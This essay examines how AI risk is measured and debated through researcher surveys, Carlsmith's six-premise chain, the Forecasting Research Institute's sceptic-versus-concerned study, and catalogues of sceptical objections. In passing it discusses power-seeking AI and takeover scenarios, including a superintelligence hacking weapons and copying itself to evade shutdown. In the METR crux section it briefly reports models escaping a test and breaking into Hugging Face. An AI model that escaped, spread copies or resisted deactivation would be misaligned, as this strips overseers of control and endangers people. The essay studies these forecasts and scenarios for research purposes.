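An argument about who answers these surveys began with AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Public figures repeated a claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* disputes the claim and recommends a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who was also unconvinced. Only 738 of about 4,300 researchers replied to the survey, and only about a fifth of those answered any one version of the extinction question.

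The second of these numbers is less damaging than it looks. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can include more questions. The people who saw one of these questions are therefore a fair sample of everyone who replied. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

The views of people who never replied are harder to know. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will build a machine able to outdo humans at every task. If many sceptics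 declined for the same reason, the survey would overstate researchers' concern. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do work for strangers who email her. Her reason is less worrying, though she suspects that such refusals leave too many junior people in the sample.

AI Impacts has good evidence that this effect is small. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered a first question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. That was the same as the median for all respondents, so enthusiasts for the topic can't have produced it. AI Impacts also notes that O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, although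 it isn't a neutral judge of a competing survey.

Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey results when people know the topic in advance. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, before the event started. The wording, the date and the kind of people also differed between the two surveys, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap in their results.

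Dietterich also complained that most respondents don't carry out a careful risk analysis. The best defence against his first complaint strengthens this one, because if people who have hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, careful thought can't have produced the number. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so more thought doesn't seem to remove the worry, but it doesn't do much to settle the figure either.

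Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. One version of the 2023 survey question asked for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to occur, so it can't be more likely, but its median was 10%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Researchers in the 2023 survey also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116.

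AI Impacts mentions an even more extreme case from an earlier experiment, in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% rather than 5%. That seems right, but an answer of 5% still means something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

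Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks rough guesses are still worth having because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried. The surveys refute that claim, but they give a concerned reader much less help in deciding what to say to a researcher who answered 1%. Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, objected that the questions never specified how extinction would happen. A surveyor can fix this by spelling out the mechanism and asking about each part of it.

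### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six come true by 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance of the chain so far | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building the systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
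| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

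Each figure in the last column is the final 5.1% divided by the probability of that premise. The column shows where an argument could have raised Carlsmith's estimate most. Proving the third or fifth premise would have multiplied the estimate by two and a half, while proving the sixth would have made almost no difference.

Asking about each step also separates people who, like Ana and Ben, reach the same conclusion for different reasons. If one reader copies all of Carlsmith's numbers but gives the first premise only 5%, and another copies them but gives the third only 3%, both end up at about 0.4%. They would give the same answer to a survey that asked for a single number. But if the systems then arrive, the first reader's estimate rises to 7.9% and the second's to 0.6%.

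A researcher who surveys a group this way has to multiply each person's probabilities together before combining results across the group. If six sceptics each give 5% to a different premise and 95% to the other five, each of them puts the chance of catastrophe at about 4%. But because no two of them doubt the same premise, the median answer for every premise is 95%. Multiplying those six medians gives 74%, which would make the sceptics look alarmed.

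### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, collected reviews of the report from people who estimated probabilities for the same premises. Their totals varied enormously. The last column of the table gives the probability that would produce each total if a person assigned it to each of the six premises.

| Estimate from 2021 | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | Equivalent probability for each premise |
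|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | 8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 41% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 2% | 52% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5% | 61% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% | 67% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 65% | 93% |
| Nate Soares, head of MIRI | at least 77% | 96% |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than the totals suggest. Nanda's estimate is 18 times Aschenbrenner's, but raising each premise from 41% to 67% would be enough to produce that gap. Two people that far apart on one question would probably say they disagreed somewhat. Aschenbrenner later wrote an essay that served as one of the warnings in Field's experiment, so his low estimate for this particular chain in 2021 didn't mean he was unconcerned about advanced AI.

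To reach his figure of one in five million, Thorstad would have to find nearly every premise improbable, or at least one of them almost impossible. Being a little more cautious than Carlsmith at each step would not produce a number that low. In later blog posts he concentrated on instrumental convergence. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but thinks this falls far short of showing that AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. A reader worried about AI risk who wants to change his mind could start there. Soares is just as far from Carlsmith in the other direction. His total of 77% requires every premise to have a probability of at least 77%, and Carlsmith gave four of the six less than that.

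### Critics who reject the list

Soares also doubted that a list of this kind was the right way to think about the problem. His colleague Yudkowsky had earlier described the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

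The multiplication was correct. The likely mistake was in the later probabilities, which should have assumed that Trump had already survived the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived five stages has shown that the doubts about him were wrong, so he deserves better odds at the sixth. Similarly, anyone estimating the fifth premise in Carlsmith's chain has to imagine a world where power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and the people in charge failed to prevent it. It is easy to forget this and estimate the premise for today's world. But a single surprising election is weak evidence that people usually make this mistake, and someone could use the label to dismiss any long argument they disliked.

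In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues instead that survival requires several things to go right: the state of the world, the technical problem of alignment, and the conduct of the organisations that build the systems. If survival required six things and each had an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. But Cappelen and colleagues describe survival stories of which any one would be enough. Two people could therefore agree about most of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about whether catastrophe requires a long run of failures or survival requires a long run of successes, and none of the premises on Carlsmith's list covers that question.

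A list of premises can also leave out other routes to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated only the chance of a catastrophe that follows his chain of premises, but the total chance from AI includes catastrophes that don't follow it. Someone who believes the accumulative hypothesis could give his chain 1% and still put the overall chance at 20%, so it would be a serious mistake to read the 1% as scepticism about AI risk.

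Sceptics have reasons for refusing to fill in the numbers. A researcher who sees AI as a tool may think "seeking power" is the wrong description of any program, as it would be of a spreadsheet. If the form requires an answer, she will enter a number close to zero for the third or fourth premise. A reader might then conclude that she trusts engineers to make power-seeking machines safe, when she actually rejects the idea that such machines will exist. Dietterich's refusal to assume human-level AI causes the same problem for a survey, since someone who won't grant the first premise may have no considered view about the fifth. Others think numbers this uncertain should play no part in policy, and a probability can't express that objection.

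It helps to ask for an overall probability before asking about the steps. If a person says 20% overall but her six answers multiply to 2%, she may have made an arithmetic mistake, forgotten to assume the earlier premises when estimating the later ones, or have another route to catastrophe in mind. You can usually find out which by asking a follow-up question. A critic who rejects the steps altogether can write her own list of what would have to happen before she would expect a catastrophe. If her list has no steps in common with Carlsmith's, comparing their probabilities is pointless until they agree on what they are estimating.

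## A structured collaboration between sceptics and the concerned

People who fill in a survey never hear how an opponent would reply to their answers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had sceptics and concerned people argue about AI for eight weeks while both groups estimated the same probabilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* (2025). By the end, each side could state most of the other's case, but they disagreed almost as much as before.

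### The tournament that came first

The study grew out of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate predictions), and others were experts on particular risks. FRI rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. The groups disagreed less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

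Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum popular with concerned people, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought AI was overhyped, and he wasn't ready to argue with them. If such misunderstandings had caused the gap, a longer and better discussion should have narrowed it.

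### Eleven on each side

FRI set up the 2023 study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together and agree in advance on what evidence would move each side. FRI chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. It also found 11 concerned people whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

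The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. A future in which AI runs the world and humans live comfortably but without power would not count, although Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe.

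The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, who is concerned about AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with AI-risk experts. The two groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

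Together they produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all about whether some event would happen by 2030. FRI turned the best into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues gave every participant an alias. Blake, Gus, Yael and the others quoted below are real people under those aliases, unlike Ana and Ben, who are invented.

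### What changed in eight weeks

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, though not always because the sceptics had persuaded them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another, who went from 65% to 55%, had moved some probability to futures in which AI takes over without making humans extinct, and those fell outside FRI's definition. Only one clearly cited a new reason for thinking extinction less likely, which was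 that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly for related species than they had assumed.

Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One of the five had said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. They then realised that anyone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now, and multiplied their estimate by ten. They later raised it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

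### How well each side summarised the other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and grouped the answers under headings. The table compares the headings.

| Argument | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|
| *Sceptics:* many things would have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| *Sceptics:* killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| *Sceptics:* theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
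| *Sceptics:* people can probably control AI | Yes |
| *Sceptics:* there is little evidence that AIs will want to harm us | No |
| *Sceptics:* 2100 is too soon | No |
| *Concerned:* survival requires many things to go right | No |
| *Concerned:* past frequencies are a poor guide to something this new | Yes |
| *Concerned:* progress is fast | Yes |
| *Concerned:* instrumental convergence is likely | Yes |
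| *Concerned:* nobody knows how to align such systems | Yes |
| *Concerned:* competition makes developers careless | Yes |

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the first argument on the concerned group's list was missing from the sceptics' version of the list. The commenter is right, though the only survey answer quoted for that argument is one line from Yael, who wrote that non-extinction "looks conjunctive", meaning that it requires several things to happen. Others had made the same point to the sceptics during the project. Wesley told Blake on a call that very few of the many ways the future could go left humans alive. So some sceptics had heard the argument, but apparently none thought it was one of the best three.

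The omission matters because this was one of the deepest differences between the groups. Teshi, who was concerned, observed that sceptics listed the events needed for extinction and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned people did the same with the events needed for survival. Soares made much the same point when he objected to Carlsmith's list.

The concerned group's summary also had gaps. It left out the sceptics' view that 2100 is too soon, which turned out to explain much of the disagreement. Some members came close to identifying this view. Quentin, for example, thought the sceptics' most helpful point was how long it takes to build a new technology into the economy.

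This was a weaker test than an ideological Turing test, because FRI's own staff judged how closely the answers matched the other side's views and nobody had to pass as an opponent. Some answers would probably have done well in a Turing test anyway. Blake, a sceptic, wrote as one of the concerned, beginning "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding" and complaining that the sceptics had no convincing answer to instrumental convergence. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some participants still felt that the other side had misunderstood them.

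### Measuring how much a crux matters

Hardly any question about 2030 could reverse a forecast for 2100, as a double crux should, so Rosenberg and colleagues measured how far the answer would be expected to move a forecast. They call this the value of information. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

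D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much accuracy a forecaster gains on average by switching from q to p when p is right. It gives a move from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than its size in percentage points would suggest. FRI compared each result with the largest possible value, the gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

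The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Blake and Yael were a typical pair.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | Gap measured with D |
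|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

For Yael, the formula gives a VOI of 0.0032, or 1.35% of her maximum. For Blake it gives about 0.01% of his.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect once the crux is settled. Disagreement here is D from Blake to Yael plus D from Yael to Blake, shown in the last column of the table. Blake and Yael also disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI takes the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected disagreement is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% less than the current 0.493.

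The report takes 5.35% off the 22.7-point gap, which leaves 21.48 points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. Either way, the best crux they could find would narrow the gap by roughly one point.

### Why the best crux did so little

Blake's forecast hardly depends on the answer, so the two can converge only if Yael changes hers. She moves towards him, by 3.5 points, only if the testers find nothing. If they find these abilities, she becomes more worried and the gap grows. The same pattern appeared across the two groups, but for a different reason. The median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1% after such a finding, but that sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

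The arithmetic also limits what any crux can do, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. If Blake and Yael gave the crux the same probability, each would expect no change on average, and their expected disagreement by this measure could not fall. It falls only because they gave different probabilities, which supports Sabien's condition that a double crux must be something the two people disagree about.

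A combination of several surprises might move people much further than any one of them, but FRI did not ask about combinations.

The table below shows the groups' median answers to some of the other questions. Before hearing any of these answers, the median concerned participant's estimate was 25% and the median sceptic's was 0.10%.

| By 2030 | Concerned: how likely | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
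|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

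Each side's most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants were probably assuming that if people they trusted had changed their minds, something must have happened to justify it, rather than saying they would simply follow the crowd. They did not trust the other side as much. Gus, a sceptic, said that if alignment researchers didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should change his mind just because they changed theirs. The question of whether alignment researchers would change their minds would be expected to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%.

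Two favourite topics of public debate, economic growth of 4% a year and a law requiring companies to test AI before release, would not have changed the median estimate on either side. Much faster growth mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but its members disagreed about what it would mean. Vincent said that if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, he would raise his estimate to 60%, because such growth would show that AI had become very powerful. Stella said she would lower hers to 1%, because it would show that people could control AI that powerful.

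### Where the sides differed

The sceptics expected AI progress to continue. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the concerned group gave 88%. So a concerned reader who answers these sceptics with evidence of rapid progress would be arguing for something most of them already accept.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI was developed. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said never. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and long delays before new systems were widely used. They gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with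 4% from the concerned group.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical human well-being below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

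Over a thousand years, the sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as the concerned. James said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. But the two groups may have had different disasters in mind. For the period before 2100, sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable, for instance through mass surveillance, and the concerned group gave 2%. Sceptics gave only a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately wipe out humanity, while the concerned group gave 12%. FRI did not break down the forecasts for later centuries in this way, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the groups feared the same thing.

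The other large disagreement was over how much to trust a long argument. Blake thought that theories usually fail when tested against reality, and compared the case for AI risk to the panic over the millennium bug. Concerned participants replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology this unusual, or cited a different precedent, that the arrival of humans drove many large animals to extinction. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, that AI would kill everyone or that humans would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

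Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about how to interpret this. One wondered whether the concerned trust long arguments in general or only this one, which would look like special pleading. Another thought they had no choice but to make a long argument, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that it never has. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments any more reliable, and that it is a very bad sign for an argument if it fails to persuade people with a record of good predictions. That objection would be strong if the record covered questions like this one, but most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from political events less than two years ahead, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over periods as long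 as those at issue here.

People who disagreed about the probabilities also didn't always disagree about policy. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Another sceptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die.

### How much weight the study can bear

The report calls its evidence that the dispute isn't caused by misunderstanding "moderate" in its opening summary but "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" is the better description, because FRI had no comparison group, so it can't tell how far people would have moved by reading alone, and it chose participants because they disagreed sharply and seemed pleasant to work with. The sceptics also did most of the studying, so the study is better evidence that sceptics can learn the case for concern and still reject it than that concerned people gave the sceptics'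 case equal attention. It does count against Field's suggestion that many sceptics mainly need an introduction to the subject.

These sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters. A machine-learning researcher who thinks current methods are a dead end might name different cruxes. Open Philanthropy's role is also awkward, because it paid for the study, helped to choose one side, and would supply the panel to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The results don't obviously favour Open Philanthropy, since the concerned side failed to persuade the sceptics, but a sceptical organisation might have picked different representatives for both groups.

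With 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers could change the ranking of cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the original participants. The concerned group's top questions mostly kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

The individual answers were unstable as well. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

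People also misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because politicians had started paying attention. Listing cruxes requires people to predict how their own views will change, which few have practice doing.

Such small changes of mind may be normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on research whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had run new studies together, while the forecasters had produced only arguments and estimates, not new evidence about AI. The forecasters therefore had less reason to change their minds.

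### The cruxes since 2023

Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but recent progress in AI bears on some of them. One is whether AI will solve one of David Hilbert's remaining problems, one of the Millennium Prize problems, or the Collatz conjecture.

The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither side thought it would matter much to the risk. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's estimate was lower if it happened, at 20% against about 24%. News of an AI's mathematical proof therefore doesn't address these sceptics' reasons for doubting the risk, because they never argued that AI was safe for lack of such a proof.

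The same goes for programming. Both groups thought it likely that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug by 2030. A professor had suggested almost exactly this milestone to Field and colleagues, but it made no difference to the median sceptic here.

The METR question is harder to judge. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, they showed some of the skills it describes. But the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, including the ability to avoid deactivation. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post found that last condition ambiguous, and thought one reading made it much harder to meet than the others, because a leading model needs specialised servers and moving it would take a team of human engineers. Two people could therefore see the same break-in in 2030 and disagree about whether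 it met the conditions of their crux.

### Later work by the institute

FRI has since tried to find better questions. In August 2024 it announced the results of a study using "conditional trees", in which experts build a branching set of questions, each depending on the answers to earlier ones. FRI said the method produced more informative questions about AI risk than existing forecasting platforms had (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024).

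A pilot study with METR (2025) tied forecasts more closely to tests that someone might run. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters considered several imagined test results. For each, they estimated how likely AI was to speed up its own development and how that would affect society. If a test later produces one of those results, researchers can check whether the participants change their views as they said they would. That would fill a gap left by the 2023 study, though 18 people is still a small group.

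The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also begun to score the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy over the first three years gives no reason to trust one group more than the other about 2100. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI says it plans to use the 2030 questions to find out whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk.

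## Inferring objections from published writing

Few critics of AI risk would spend eight weeks on a forecasting study, and most have never been interviewed about their cruxes. But many have published essays and posts or talked to journalists, and anyone can study their words without their help. Reading also doesn't change a critic's opinions, whereas Gates's arguments changed some of the answers. However, readers can't ask follow-up questions, so they have to fill any gaps in the reasoning themselves.

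### Catalogues of objections

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), he sorts about 35 objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He answers most of them in a few sentences each. For example, some people say we can always turn off a dangerous AI. He replies that computer viruses are a very primitive kind of malevolent AI, and nobody can simply turn those off.

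Such a list is useful for preparing an interview because it includes objections that are easy to forget, such as the view that smarter beings deserve to replace us. But its entries are objections to different conclusions. People who say safety research is a waste of effort because AI can never be safe may be more pessimistic than Yampolskiy. Others, who want to keep quiet about the risk to protect research funding, could accept all five steps of the argument for catastrophe.

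A short heading can also leave out part of an objection. Yampolskiy quotes a Facebook post by Yann LeCun under the heading that self-preservation drives have to be programmed in, and replies that research shows they appear without being programmed. LeCun had already considered this possibility in the post, where he imagined a robot that destroys everything in its path to fetch a coffee. He said that engineers talented enough to build it would have to be extremely stupid to leave out obvious safeguards. A reply to him would have to show that competent engineers could try to build safeguards and fail, which better evidence for instrumental convergence doesn't do.

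*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, classifies objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Classifying objections this way means treating them as mistaken before anyone has examined them. One of the survey's headings is "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry", which is close to the argument Scott Alexander attributed to Tyler Cowen.

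Under another heading, "Crux of Time Illusion", the survey cites the 2019 interview with Rohin Shah, who is hardly a sceptic but expected weaker AI systems to give people early warnings of danger. According to a footnote, he meant that progress would be gradual, not that it would take a long time. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, condensed the survey into a web page, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*. Its section on time is headed "We'll have a long time to prepare" and omits the point about warnings. A campaigner who learned the objection there might show Shah how fast AI is improving, but Shah could agree and still expect the warnings to come first.

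PauseAI's page consists of six such claims, each followed by a rebuttal. It doesn't name or quote any critics, so readers can't check whether anyone holds the claims in that form. This makes the page a poor basis for deciding what a particular sceptic thinks, though the approach may be acceptable in a leaflet for new volunteers.

### Explaining scepticism by its causes

In his 2021 paper, Yampolskiy also suggests reasons why people are sceptical: they may lack training in AI safety, specialise in another part of AI, be professional sceptics, be unfamiliar with the literature, have met only weak versions of the argument, or have careers and money at stake. Both sides make that last accusation. Yampolskiy calls sceptics very smart and ethical people, but he also compares denying AI risk to denying climate change.

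One of Yampolskiy's examples shows how explaining a critic's scepticism can take the place of answering it. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, said that all doomsday scenarios involve a long series of if-then steps and that a failure at any one of them "would negate the apocalypse". Yampolskiy quotes this as evidence that professional sceptics are predisposed to question everything. The 2023 survey quotes the end of the same sentence under the heading about being unsure, and replies that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it becomes more complex. Neither response addresses Shermer's argument that many things would have to go wrong, which the sceptical forecasters also made.

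Correctly explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, since a person who doubts everything will sometimes be right. Sceptics make the same mistake about people like Yampolskiy. He collects dozens of the labels they use, including "technophobic", "paranoid" and a "Frankenstein complex", all of which describe the believer's psychology without addressing the argument. If a lack of training disqualifies psychologists and web developers who doubt the risk, it also disqualifies those who fear it. Yampolskiy acknowledges in passing that untrained people comment on both sides.

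Some of these explanations can at least be tested. Yampolskiy recommends education because he thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent weeks on the subject and remained unconvinced, so this must be less difficult than he thinks. The suggestion that a critic has met only weak versions of the argument is more useful, because one can ask which version they read and offer a better one.

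Motives are much harder to establish from a text than objections. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say at the start of their paper that they hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later they write, more sensibly, that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.

### Rebuilding a remark as an argument

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues took more care over the reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, writing out three popular arguments as numbered premises so that readers can see exactly which claim the team disputes. Their Checkpoints for Intervention Argument began with the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark in his book *Enlightenment Now* that one can always imagine a doomsday computer that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof. Pinker added, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: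 don't build one."

From this and two other sources they built the following argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
3. At any checkpoint, humans have an opportunity to intervene.

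They conclude that humans can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Only the first checkpoint comes from Pinker. The next three come from a 2023 magazine essay by the AI researcher Blake Richards and colleagues, and the last comes from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise what they are about to build and cooperate to stop it. AI models have developed abilities their makers did not predict, and no leading company joined the six-month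 pause an open letter called for in 2023.

The reconstructed argument is missing a premise. Its conclusion is only that humans *can* prevent a catastrophe, and many concerned people agree, which is why they campaign. A sceptic also needs the premise that people *will* use one of these opportunities in time, and the evidence about the pause bears on that premise. Anyone who wants to know whether the checkpoints reassure Pinker should ask him about it first.

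Pinker would probably accept that building such a machine is a choice, but he might not recognise the rest as his view. He could have meant that no sensible engineer would combine those four features, which is an argument about design, like LeCun's. The number of later checkpoints would then hardly matter. The point about unpredicted abilities would still be a fair reply, but the points about hacking and hidden copies would not, because he advised against building the machine at all.

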